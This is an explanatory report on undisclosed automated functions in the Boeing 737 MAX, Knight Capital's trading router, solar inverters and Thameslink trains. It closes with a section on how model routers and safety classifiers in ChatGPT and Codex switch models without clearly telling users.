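Another part of the FAA, the Aircraft Certification Service, preferred to require new software and leave the take-off procedure unchanged. Supporters of this option argued that a changed procedure could add to pilots' workload and create new hazards. For example, a crew who shut off the air supply for take-off would have to remember to restore it during the climb, or the cabin would not pressurise properly. The changed procedure would apply to every MAX take-off, whereas the smoke had affected only two flights, and pilots already had a procedure for dealing with it.

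The FAA's Corrective Action Review Board, which had the final say, met in November 2024 and decided the problem did not warrant immediate action, and the agency never issued the emergency directive that AVweb had expected within days. The FAA would instead follow its standard process for requiring a change to the aircraft, according to KSL's *FAA will not require immediate 737 MAX engine action after bird strikes*.

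Pilots also disagreed, with one large union thinking the existing procedures were effective and another warning that this view played down how badly such an event could go. The Allied Pilots Association, which represents American Airlines pilots, objected that the official guidance required pilots to act fast, and that rushing leads to mistakes.

The Transportation Department's inspector general began an audit of the FAA's decision in April 2025 and published the report a year later. *FAA Followed Its Policy When Responding to Fume Events* (a shortened title) cleared the agency of breaking its own rules, but the auditors found that the review board had not addressed all the investigators' concerns. The investigators thought the FAA's method of assessing the risk "relied too heavily on human judgement" and might not be conservative enough.

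So far the board's decision has held up. As of January 2026 the auditors knew of no further activations, though American carriers alone were flying 612 MAX aircraft with these engines in May 2025. Activations therefore seem reassuringly rare, but that is little guide to how the next crew would cope. The New Orleans captain was a check pilot, who tests other pilots, and he was flying in clear daylight. He told investigators that at night or in bad weather the situation would have been "extremely challenging". The FAA had chosen to rely on pilots instead of changing the take-off, so it needed to make sure that they were ready, and it had not done so.

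### Telling pilots and training them

The NTSB made five recommendations in June 2025, in *Mitigations Concerning Load Reduction Device Activation in CFM International LEAP-1B Engines*. In the one it marked urgent, it asked the FAA to make sure that airlines told their LEAP-1B pilots about the New Orleans flight and about Boeing's changes to the manual and handbook. In the other four, it asked Boeing and CFM to finish the software fix, regulators to make it compulsory, and American, European and Chinese regulators to find out whether related engines on the Airbus A320neo and China's Comac C919 had the same problem.

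EASA followed in July with advice for airlines that fly any LEAP engine. Many of them have mixed fleets, so it suggested telling pilots which aircraft have the device. It also wanted airlines to stress in training that crews should be prepared for dense cockpit smoke whenever an engine suffers severe damage or vibration. FlightGlobal had reported that April that the device had not activated on any A320neo in service, but that at least one airline had already warned its A320neo pilots.

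The inspector general's April 2026 audit found that flight simulators did not adequately incorporate the load reduction device and did not simulate smoke and fumes in the cockpit. Crews could therefore practise an engine failure after a bird strike without experiencing the smoke that had surprised the New Orleans pilots. The auditors asked the FAA to notify pilots of the risk and make sure airlines trained them for it, and the FAA agreed.

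The NTSB examined the training in more detail in *Develop Realistic Scenario-Based Simulated Training for Smoke in the Cockpit Events* (May 2026). No American rule requires airline pilots to experience simulated cockpit smoke during proficiency checks. Instructors decide whether to include a smoke scenario, and those who do simply tell the crew that the cockpit is filling with smoke. The New Orleans captain said that talking about stress and surprise in a briefing room had not prepared him for either.

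According to FAA guidance, a typical large airliner can clear dense cockpit smoke in about 90 seconds. But the 90 seconds start when the crew begin the emergency procedure, and pilots who cannot see their switches may take a while to begin. Training that does not simulate the loss of vision misses this delay.

The NTSB looked at several ways of adding smoke to simulator training. Some business-jet simulators have smoke generators, but the smoke sets off the simulator's own fire alarm unless somebody bypasses it first. A cheaper option is the darkened lenses that firefighters wear inside their breathing masks. The NTSB tried these in a simulator with the FAA, Boeing and Southwest's pilots' union, and the evaluators better understood how hard it is to work through a checklist in smoke. FedEx was testing a display inside the oxygen mask that lets pilots see while they land.

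In two of its three recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to develop standard, realistic smoke training with the industry and then include it in the guidance its inspectors use. In the third, it asked two airline associations to publicize the New Orleans flight and encourage such training. Most of this would help with smoke from any source, which is a good reason to do it even if the load reduction device never activates again. The FAA hears nearly every day of flights declaring emergencies over cockpit smoke.

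### The software fix

Boeing and CFM are developing software that will detect when the load reduction device has acted and close the air valve automatically. On the New Orleans flight, the valve did not close until the engine slowed down. The NTSB expects the new software to close it sooner, which would reduce the smoke and leave the crew with less to do. Some oil may still get through before the valve closes, so pilots will need the training as well.

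The work has taken longer than Boeing's initial reaction suggested. In January 2024 the company told the FAA that the New Orleans event did not meet its criteria for a safety issue, then changed its mind three days later. That July, Boeing and the FAA agreed on a timetable of more than three years for a permanent change. In mid-2025 Aviation Week expected the software in the first quarter of 2026. The April 2026 audit projected that it would arrive later that year and be installed across the affected fleet by mid-2028. Broderick reported in *Boeing and CFM Are Closing In On Leap Safety Fix* that CFM was close to finishing its part and that the FAA planned to make the change mandatory.

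The inspector general warned that delays would leave pilots and passengers exposed for longer, and that the number of aircraft needing the software was growing as Boeing built more. According to the trade site FOD News, the audit also found that the FAA had set no formal point at which it would reconsider the alternative take-off procedure if the schedule slipped.

The new software will also be an automated control function. It will shut off the air supply from one engine without a command, and a false detection could make it do so on a healthy engine. That is probably a much smaller problem than a cockpit full of smoke, but pilots will need to know about the software to understand why the air supply has stopped.

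### A late warning about the flight computer

In August 2026 Boeing told every airline that flies the 737 about a fault in the MAX's flight management computer. An airline had reported it to Boeing in November 2024, according to CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*.

The fault affects vertical navigation, a function that automatically follows the planned heights along a route. It can occur if a crew has changed the programmed flight plan and abandons a landing after using the autopilot on a precision approach. Vertical navigation may then disengage and leave the aircraft in a simpler automatic pitch mode. The autopilot stays on, and Boeing says all pilots are trained to land without vertical navigation. But they would have to take extra steps on their next approach, when they are busy and close to the ground.

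This is a known fault that Boeing disclosed late, not a hidden function. Nobody designed vertical navigation to drop out this way, and pilots already know what vertical navigation does and how to fly without it. But in the cockpit, the result could be much like the uncommanded mode changes that pilots reported to Sarter and Woods more than 30 years earlier. A pilot who has heard of the fault can watch for the change.

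Boeing decided in February 2025 that the fault was not a safety issue. It opened a formal safety review only in 2026, after airlines had sent more information, and still told them in a bulletin that there was no immediate safety issue. Boeing had initially reached similar conclusions about the false altimeter readings in 2004 and about the smoke in Havana. It may well be right about the flight computer, but a problem too small to count as a safety issue can still be worth explaining to pilots, particularly if the correction is years away. In the bulletin, Boeing promised updated guidance for pilots in November 2026 and new software in 2028, and it says it is trying to release both sooner.

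The fault is in versions 14 and 14.1 of the computer's software. Alaska, American, Southwest and United told CBS News that none of their MAX aircraft in service used the affected software, and Southwest and United refused to accept new aircraft with it. The FAA had certified the smallest variant, the MAX 7, with version 14, and Boeing was using 14.1 in certification tests of the larger MAX 10. In September 2026 the FAA said it would convene its Corrective Action Review Board, which had also ruled on the smoke, and would act at once if it identified a safety concern.

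## Knight Capital and the trading function left in old code

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, after a software update set off a function the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight maintained the software itself, but its staff struggled to work out what was sending the orders. Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, by contrast, had engineers who could have explained MCAS and ATR if asked.

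The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case brought against the firm by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Knight accepted it without admitting or denying the findings.

### How the router knew when to stop

Knight bought and sold shares for its customers and for itself, and accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Part of this trading went through SMARS, an automated router that decided where to send each order and how to split it, because a single exchange might not have enough shares on offer. Knight called the original order the parent order and the pieces child orders.

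A router has to keep count of the shares it has bought. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router sends child orders for 100 at a time, it must stop after ten successful purchases, or it will buy more than the customer ordered.

According to the SEC, Power Peg was an old function in SMARS that kept sending child orders until it had filled the parent order. The SEC did not explain what trading strategy it served. A counter added up the shares traded so far so that Power Peg would stop once the parent order was filled. Power Peg was activated by a flag, a yes-or-no setting sent with the order.

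Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order with the right flag could still start it. In 2005 Knight wanted to use the counter for another application and moved it to an earlier point in the router's sequence. This cut Power Peg off from the counter, so it would no longer stop when it had filled the customer's order. In the example above, it would have kept sending child orders after the tenth. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move, so nobody discovered the problem.

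### One flag with two meanings

The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a new programme for retail investors' orders on 1 August 2012. The SEC had approved it only on 3 July. Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part, and reused Power Peg's flag to trigger that code. Knight planned to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that the flag could start only the new code.

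This was safe only if the change reached every server. Knight installed the new code a few servers at a time from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight, and nobody else checked the work. As a result, the flag had a different meaning on that server than on the other seven.

Reusing the flag made a small slip much more dangerous. If Knight had chosen a new flag, the eighth server might have mishandled the new orders, but those orders probably would not have started Power Peg.

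When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, flagged orders started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded the parent orders as complete but did not pass this information to the router.

Power Peg processed 212 parent orders from customers that morning, producing more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is nearly 19,000 trades per order and about 1,500 per second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them back.

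The orders also moved the market. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10 percent. Some other traders got worse prices as a result, and some got better ones. Wagner (2012) reported in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* that shares in Wizzard Software rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before. He also gave Knight's final figure for the trading loss, $461.1 million. The $440 million in many early accounts was preliminary.

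### Ninety-seven emails

Knight's computers had produced a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent automated emails in response to some orders for the new programme that were for trading before the opening. The emails referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight's staff by the time the market opened.

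Nobody acted on the messages or used them to diagnose the problem later. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. They indicated a fault, but did not reach anyone who was watching for one.

It is unclear how much the emails would have helped anyone who read them. Someone who had never heard of Power Peg would have learned a name to search for, but someone who remembered it as an obsolete function might have been reassured by the word "disabled". The message did not mention the missing code on the eighth server or the absent counter.

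### The remedy that spread the fault

Soon after the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in what Knight called the 33 Account. This account temporarily held trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order, and Power Peg was producing such trades. But the account also collected positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where this position had come from.

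Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff could recognise a breach only if they already knew the limit. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the 33 Account, and the unwanted positions eventually grew to more than 3,000 times that.

Gulf News' *Knight Group trading loss linked to old software* cites two unnamed people who said staff looked through eight sets of software before finding the cause. The sources may have meant the copies on the eight servers. The router stayed connected to the market during the search.

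In one attempt to stop the orders, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg and were still receiving flagged orders. Without the new code, the flag started Power Peg there too, so all eight servers now had the fault.

Returning to the last version that worked was a sensible thing to try, though it looks absurd in hindsight. The system had worked for years and began to misbehave on the first day of a new program, so the staff had good reason to suspect the new program. Rolling back is a standard response, as the engineer John Allspaw pointed out in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013). The staff apparently did not know that the same orders could start an old function.

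Knight's staff could have put Power Peg out of reach by copying the new code to the eighth server, nearly the opposite of what they tried, or by disconnecting that server. Disconnecting the whole router was the only override that would have worked without their knowing about Power Peg. But Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved strangely, and had not told its technology staff when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. It did have automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, which stopped trading when losses passed a limit.

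Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman argued in *Preventing Crashes* that firms which must quote prices continuously are reluctant to stop trading when they suspect a malfunction, because they fear punishment for breaking the quoting rule. This is plausible in general, but the SEC did not report that this fear influenced anyone at Knight.

Min and Borch, who interviewed people across the algorithmic trading industry, describe strategies that respond within millionths of a second and leave little room for human intervention. Knight's staff could not have caught the first bad orders, but they had 45 minutes to stop the later ones, about four times as long as Lion Air flight 610 lasted. Knight was losing roughly $10 million a minute, so stopping the router even halfway through would probably have saved a great deal of money.

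### What the SEC found missing

The SEC charged Knight under its 2010 market access rule, which requires firms that send orders to exchanges to have controls against erroneous orders and excessive financial exposure. The SEC (2013) called this its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight agreed to pay $12 million and to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, order routers and response to incidents.

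The SEC found that Knight had no written procedures for developing and installing code on SMARS, although other groups in the firm had them. Knight did not require a second technician to review installations, and it had no rule for testing unused code after changing it. The SEC thought that a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server and prevented the accident. A test in 2005 could have revealed the lost counter.

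Other findings concerned the limits on what the router could do:

- Knight had controls against erroneous orders in the systems that fed SMARS, but not enough at the point where orders left it. Nothing compared the orders going out with those that had come in.
- A cap on order prices did not apply to the 212 orders, because they had arrived before the market opened for use in the opening auction.
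- Knight had no limit on the firm's total exposure that would automatically block further orders.

The control on outgoing orders is the most relevant one for a hidden function, because it would have worked even if nobody knew that Power Peg existed. Comparing the 212 incoming orders with the millions of outgoing ones would have shown that something was wrong. A double-check of the installation would have taken less work, but it would have caught only this particular mistake.

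Before the accident, Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. They mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned, and later reviews did not cover the unused code on the servers. The firm's written description of its trading systems was also incomplete. An early version omitted a trading group that produced a significant share of the firm's orders, and one trading desk was missing until July 2012. These omissions suggest that Knight was unlikely to notice a function that had not run since 2003.

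Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday. Knight changed the system involved and added a check of the test data to a list. The SEC criticised this response as too narrow because Knight did not ask whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

### A list of violations or an explanation

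Allspaw objected to people treating the SEC's order as an explanation of the accident. He wrote on Kitchen Soap that the SEC's job was to compare what Knight did with what the rules required, and that a list of things people failed to do does not explain why their actions made sense to them at the time. The order omits much that an accident investigator would want to know, such as why the technician was confident that the installation was complete, whether similar emails had arrived on ordinary days, and why staff believed that removing the new code would help.

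This is a good reason for caution about the emails in particular. If the same system sent dozens of messages every morning, staff ignored these 97 out of habit rather than through a lapse that day.

The objection is weaker against the SEC's findings on limits, because anyone could have foreseen that a router might one day send too many orders. One reader replied beneath the post that order routers need independent controls to contain the damage, whatever a firm's software practices, and that the SEC had required these controls in advance.

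Clearfield and his co-authors, one of them a former NTSB investigator, noted that securities trading had no equivalent of the NTSB, which investigates accidents without punishing anyone, and they wanted one for market failures. The comparison with aviation gives them some support, because the public knows what the Lion Air pilots said to each other as they searched for the right checklist, but much less about what Knight's engineers thought they were fixing.

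### How the case differs from the aircraft cases

Boeing chose to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, but nobody decided to hide Power Peg from Knight's operators. Knight had no customer to reassure about training and nothing to gain from hiding the function. The company was responsible for the software, employed the people who ran it, and bore most of the cost when it failed.

Knight knew in 2012 that the Power Peg code was still there, since the plan for the new code was to delete it. Somebody at the firm had also known in 2005 that the counter was being moved, but apparently nobody connected the two facts. By August 2012, Power Peg no longer worked as its users had known it in 2003. Ordinary customer orders now carried its flag and could trigger it, and once triggered it could no longer stop.

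That makes disclosure alone a poor remedy, because Knight would first have had to discover how Power Peg's behavior had changed, by testing it or comparing the software on its servers. The usual advice is to remove unused code. Knight was doing that when the accident happened, but missed one of eight servers.

Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). Bloomberg News reported that a $400 million rescue gave most of the company to a group of investors, and Knight ceased to be independent in 2013 when it merged with Getco, a rival that had helped to bail it out.

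## Protection settings unknown to grid and train operators

Equipment connected to an electricity grid often disconnects itself when the supply goes outside set limits. In California in 2016 and in Britain in 2019, many devices with similar settings disconnected at the same moment, which surprised the grid and train operators. These protective functions were in daily use, unlike Power Peg, a leftover that Knight's staff had lost track of.

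### Frequency, inverters and self-protection

Mains electricity is alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Its frequency is 60 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second, in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. UKERC's *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?* (2019) explains that generation and demand have to match from moment to moment. The frequency drops when generation falls short of demand and rises when generation exceeds it. Grid operators keep generation in reserve in case they suddenly lose a large source. If the frequency still falls too far, automatic relays protect the rest of the grid by cutting off blocks of customers, which is called load shedding.

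Solar panels produce direct current, so each solar plant needs inverters, electronic devices that convert it to alternating current in step with the grid. To stay in step, an inverter continually measures the grid's voltage and frequency. Its software controls how it responds if the readings look abnormal.

Disconnecting often protects a device, because abnormal voltage or current can damage it. Older rules also encouraged small generators to switch off during a disturbance to prevent islanding, in which generators keep part of the network live after a fault has separated it from the rest. But a grid needs its generators to stay connected during a disturbance, which engineers call riding through it.

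### The Blue Cut fire

The Blue Cut fire started in California's Cajon Pass on the morning of 16 August 2016 and spread towards five high-voltage lines. It caused 15 short circuits on them that day. The lines' protection cleared them all normally, within a few hundredths of a second, but the grid lost solar power after four of them. The loss after the 11:45 fault, which lasted about 42 milliseconds, was 1,178 megawatts (MW), about the output of a large power station.

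The fault had not cut off any solar plant. According to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), the inverters stopped supplying power by themselves. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's grids.) It found three causes:

| Cause | Output lost | Trigger | Return |
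|---|---|---|---|
| Misread frequency | About 700 MW | A reading of 57 Hz or less | After about five minutes |
| Momentary cessation, a pause in supply | About 450 MW | Voltage below 90 or above 110 percent of normal | Gradually, over about two minutes |
| Overcurrent on the solar panels' side | About 100 MW | Unexplained, but after a pause had begun | Not stated |

These estimates add up to slightly more than the measured total. The local utility, Southern California Edison, recorded output only about every four seconds, so it could have missed some of the loss.

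The grid's actual frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. But a short circuit distorts the voltage wave and can suddenly shift it in time. One cycle takes 16.7 milliseconds at 60 Hz and 17.5 at 57 Hz, so if an inverter calculated frequency from a single cycle, a shift of less than a millisecond could register as a drop to 57 Hz. The inverters were set to disconnect within 10 milliseconds, which left no time to check the reading against another cycle. When manufacturers played recordings of the fault back into their inverters, one model gave readings close to its 57 Hz limit.

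That limit came from one of NERC's own standards, which was meant to keep generators connected. A table in the standard gave "instantaneous trip" for 57 Hz and below on the western grid. NERC meant that generators could disconnect at those frequencies if they needed to, but manufacturers read it as a requirement. The standard also defined a range of voltages in which generators must not trip. Some manufacturers and plant owners thought this still allowed momentary cessation, because a paused inverter remains connected. Some grid contracts also expressly permitted it.

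These readings were understandable. Many manufacturers also took their default settings from a standard for small generators on local networks, because electrical codes required a certificate based on it. A plant owner who followed the code could therefore end up with settings that conflicted with NERC's standard.

### Why the simulations had not shown it

Planners use computer simulations to predict how a grid will respond to a fault. Because a grid is too large for anyone to picture, these simulations serve as the operator's model of it and, like any such model, can be incomplete.

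Even after the event, NERC's task force could not simulate the misread frequency because its software could not represent it. The task force left it out and assumed that new settings would fix it. Momentary cessation was easier to simulate, but modelers had to know that inverters did it and at what voltage. The task force replaced the existing models of solar plants in the area with a generic one that included momentary cessation.

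The new simulations showed that a single fault could make inverters supplying about 7,200 MW of solar power pause. If all of those inverters disconnected instead, the frequency would fall to about 59.37 Hz, low enough to start load shedding. NERC did not expect this extreme case to happen, and a parallel study by Southern California Edison produced a milder result. When the inverters recovered quickly from the pause, the frequency stayed at a safe level, so NERC recommended that paused inverters return to full output within five seconds.

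Once the utility and California's grid operator knew what to look for, they found that inverters had dropped out after faults eleven times by May 2017, including the four on the day of the fire. One of the later losses was 579 MW.

The manufacturer of the inverters that had misread the frequency agreed to delay their disconnection by five seconds for low frequency and two seconds for high. Momentary cessation was harder to remove. At least one manufacturer said that 40 percent of its installed inverters would need major modification, or possibly replacement, to keep supplying current at low voltage. Some other inverters were made by companies that no longer existed.

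### From Blue Cut to the 2025 alert

Correcting the frequency setting did not end the problem. NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) describes how solar plants dropped out again after another Californian fire in October 2017. They did so twice more in the spring of 2018, and in July 2020 the grid lost about 1,000 MW after a fault near San Fernando. The first such event in Texas came in May 2021, when the grid lost more than 1,100 MW at plants up to 200 miles from the fault (NERC, 2021). WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* reports four more events on the western grid in 2024, the largest of which involved wind as well as solar plants.

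By April 2025 NERC (2025) had analysed ten large events since 2016, with a combined loss of nearly 15,000 MW. About two-thirds of that loss occurred from 2020 onward, as the number of such plants grew. NERC had asked plant owners for their settings, expecting them to already have the information, but so few replied that it had to extend the deadline by two months. Some owners relied entirely on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the form. About two-thirds of the reported protection settings were tighter than the equipment needed.

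NERC also compared data from 150 plants with the models that planners used. One setting was the voltage at which a plant's controls switch into low-voltage mode. The value owners reported from the field matched the planners' model in only 27 percent of cases. Some of the mismatch may reflect mistakes on the form, since owners' field values matched the model values they entered on the same form only 35 percent of the time. This inconsistency also suggests that many owners did not know how their own plants would behave.

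In May 2025 NERC issued its alert, *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025). It urged grid companies to publish what they expected of inverters, check that models matched the installed equipment, and review plants already running. It urged plant owners to supply accurate models and keep track of changes. It also warned that a firmware update could reset a plant's controls to factory values and unintentionally undo an earlier correction. Companies had to reply to the alert, but NERC could not penalise them for ignoring its advice.

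An October 2023 order by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, led to binding rules. In July 2025 FERC's *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025) approved a standard that requires inverter-based plants to stay connected through defined disturbances. Another new standard requires owners to identify, analyse and correct unexpected losses of output, according to MRO's *Inadequate Inverter Performance and Modeling*. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) added requirements for the models. Planners will have to compare their simulations with the grid's real behaviour at least every 24 months.

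There are some signs of improvement. The *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026) of ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, record that no such event there exceeded 500 MW in 2025. But they also report that faulty frequency measurements during short circuits were still interfering with turbines and inverters, nearly ten years after the Blue Cut fire.

### The trains that stopped on 9 August 2019

Lightning struck a transmission line north of London at about 4.52 on a Friday afternoon. The Hornsea One wind farm, the Little Barford gas power station and many small generators lost output. The grid frequency fell from 50 Hz to 48.8 Hz, and load shedding cut off about a million customers.

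The power disruption of 9 August 2019 did not cut off the railway's overhead lines, and most electric trains kept running normally. The exceptions were the Class 700 and Class 717 commuter trains that Siemens had built for Govia Thameslink Railway (GTR). According to the rail regulator's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (Office of Rail and Road, 2020), within 200 milliseconds of the frequency falling to 49 Hz, their software shut down the converters that feed the motors. The trains stopped wherever they were, with reduced lighting and no air conditioning.

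Official reports disagree about how many trains shut down. In its review, GTR counted about 60 in passenger service. Drivers restarted 27 or 28 of them, and about 30 needed a technician with a laptop. National Grid ESO, which then operated Britain's transmission grid, published that review with its own findings. The regulator counted only 29 trains that shut down. It reported that 22 of them needed a technician, but its conclusion gives that number as 30. A government committee also gave a total of 60, about half of them restarted by drivers, in extracts that Resilience First (2019) published. GTR's count is probably the best, since the company had to recover the trains. The committee may have been repeating that count, so its figure may not be independent evidence.

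GTR had not expected its trains to stop at 49 Hz, and wrote that the risk "was not known prior to the power event". According to Siemens's technical specification, the trains would keep running for short periods down to 48.5 Hz, which would have been enough to prevent the stoppage that afternoon. Siemens had instead followed a note in a European standard under which trains reduce performance or disconnect their drives outside the range from 49 to 51 Hz. The main text of the same standard allows the supply to fall to 47 Hz.

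The regulator understood the shutdown as a way to keep the converters from producing electrical interference that could affect signalling. That justifies stopping a converter while the frequency is low, but not keeping it off after the frequency recovers. Siemens told the regulator that its original design would have restarted the converters automatically once the frequency rose above 49.5 Hz.

### How a software update removed the drivers' reset

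GTR was partway through updating the software on its trains. On version 3.25, a driver could clear the shutdown with a battery reset, which reboots the train and takes about ten minutes. On version 3.27, the same shutdown became a permanent lock-out that only a technician could clear.

Siemens had made this change for safety. Drivers used the battery reset to clear many kinds of fault and might not know which one had stopped the train. If the cause was a damaged component, restoring power could start a fire or electrocute somebody. Siemens therefore chose a set of serious conditions that a battery reset would no longer clear, and included low supply frequency among them. It later accepted that this was a mistake.

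Siemens had identified a real danger, and a driver who reboots a train without knowing what is wrong is a poor safeguard. But Siemens responded to drivers' lack of information by removing their override. It could instead have told them which fault had occurred, or at least let them keep the reset for faults that came from outside the train, such as low grid frequency. In that case nothing on the train was broken, and the grid returned to 50 Hz within about five minutes.

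After drivers' first attempts to restore power failed, GTR's control centre diagnosed the shutdown and told them all by radio to carry out a battery reset. The reset could not work on trains with version 3.27. GTR had 17 technicians immediately available and mobilised another 24 within the hour, but the trains were widely scattered and some were hard to reach. The company evacuated 23 trains. The rail network had 371 cancellations that day, not all of them necessarily due to these trains. Full service returned within 24 hours.

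The regulator found no breach of the rules. It asked Siemens to stop low frequency from causing permanent lock-outs and to check that every other trigger was appropriate. Siemens was already working on a patch that would let the trains recover by themselves. In the meantime, GTR kept the new software because it thought another such drop in frequency was extremely unlikely and feared that reverting to the old version would take too many trains out of service.

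### One trigger for a whole fleet

Each of these settings was reasonable, or at least tolerable, for a single device. One inverter that pauses for two minutes barely affects the grid, and railways deal with a stranded train fairly often. An engineer who assessed either failure by itself would probably rate it as minor, but that rating holds only if devices fail at different times. A voltage dip reaches every inverter over a wide area, and a fall in frequency reaches everything connected to the grid, so the function can affect the combined output of the whole fleet at once.

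The rail regulator noted that most permanent lock-outs respond to faults on one train, which are unlikely to occur on many trains at once, but a drop in grid frequency produces the same response from every train with the same software. It concluded that this collective response followed from the design but "was not an explicit intention".

Operators will not discover this kind of hidden function by using a single device. A driver could have driven a Class 700 train for years without the grid frequency falling to 49 Hz, and the owner of one solar plant sees only that plant's output fall. The manufacturer knows the setting but does not run the grid. Even if every owner had known every setting, someone would still have had to work out their combined effect.

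Differences within a fleet can limit the damage. Because GTR had not finished its update, drivers could restart about half the trains. If the update had been complete, about 60 trains would have had to wait for technicians. At Knight Capital, by contrast, an incomplete update caused the accident.

The trains' shutdown harmed passengers but, if anything, helped the grid, since a stopped train uses less power. Generators that disconnect at low frequency make the shortage worse, and some disconnected that afternoon. National Grid ESO estimated from modelling that protection acting at 49 Hz, on both generators and customers' equipment, left the grid another 200 MW short. Load shedding then disconnected 931 MW of demand, but about 581 MW of small generators disconnected at the same time, so the grid gained only about 350 MW.

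National Grid ESO did know about one such setting and planned around it every day. Small generators with a combined capacity of about 2,000 MW had relays that disconnected them if the frequency changed faster than 0.125 Hz per second. The company limited the size of the largest single source it could lose so that its loss would not trigger the relays. On 9 August it had prepared for a loss of 1,000 MW, but Hornsea One, Little Barford and a first group of small generators lost a combined 1,528 MW, and the relays then disconnected roughly 350 MW more. A lasting fix required changing the relays. The company had already worked on this with the industry for five years and expected the latest programme to take about three more.

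## Undisclosed functions around AI models

In an AI service such as ChatGPT, the company surrounds the model with other software that controls what the model reads, which requests it answers and sometimes which model answers them. Users see only the text that comes back, and they tend to think of the service as a single model with a name.

### What surrounds the model

Four kinds of function are common:

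- A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company adds before the user's message. Users normally do not see it, and the company can change it at any time.
- Classifiers are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers for subjects such as hacking or biological weapons.
- A router chooses which of several models will answer.
- A trimming function shortens long conversations, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window.

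OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released with the model, describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length before answering. The choice depends on the conversation's type and complexity, the tools it needs and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". Once a user reaches a usage limit, a smaller version of each model takes over.

The operator of an AI model depends on how the model is used. In a chat, the operator is the end user, who has to judge whether an answer is good enough to act on. A deployer is a firm that builds its own product on someone else's model, usually through an API (an interface for programs). The deployer's engineers are the operators of that product, and its customers may not know which model they are using. During a test of what a model can do, the operators are the evaluators. They need to know which model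 produced each answer, or they may attribute one model's work to another.

### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. OpenAI's tests had shown that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently.

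Later that month, some users reacted strongly to the replies they got when using GPT-4o, an older model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded with a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September. Turley said OpenAI had started testing the router, which switched models for individual messages when a conversation turned to sensitive and emotional topics. He added that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. The Decoder noted that these topics covered more than acute distress, and reported that users had identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety" among the models that took over.

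OpenAI had announced the function in advance, which Boeing did not do for pilots with MCAS. But a user who had read the announcement might have expected the router to act only in a crisis, and people can easily discuss a bereavement without being in crisis. The indication that a switch had happened was also weak, because users had to suspect one before they would think to ask. Since the router worked message by message, a user who asked afterwards might be told correctly which model was answering the question but still not learn which one had written the earlier reply.

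### Suspected hacking in Codex

In February 2026, programmers encountered a similar function in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable at cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers looked for signs of suspicious activity and sent high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in that field. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic, but warned that legitimate security work and even work unrelated to security could be rerouted. The checks applied mostly to accounts rather than single requests. Users could regain access to the newer model by verifying their identity through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

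OpenAI had therefore outlined the trigger and described the effect and an override, but it did not start notifying users of a switch until later. At the time of writing, only the newest test version of Codex's command-line program showed this notice, and OpenAI promised to add it to its other programs within days.

One subscriber's experience shows what that delay could mean. In *Ask HN* (2026), a forum thread, the subscriber wrote that Codex had suddenly become slower on the afternoon of 12 February and had a "very different feeling". After turning on detailed logs, the subscriber found that GPT-5.2 had produced the reply. A later commenter complained that the switching had returned even though they had verified their identity. The thread is weak evidence of how often the switching happened, but the log entry matches OpenAI's own description. A programmer who did not check the logs could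 easily have blamed their own instructions, and would have had no reason to apply for verified access.

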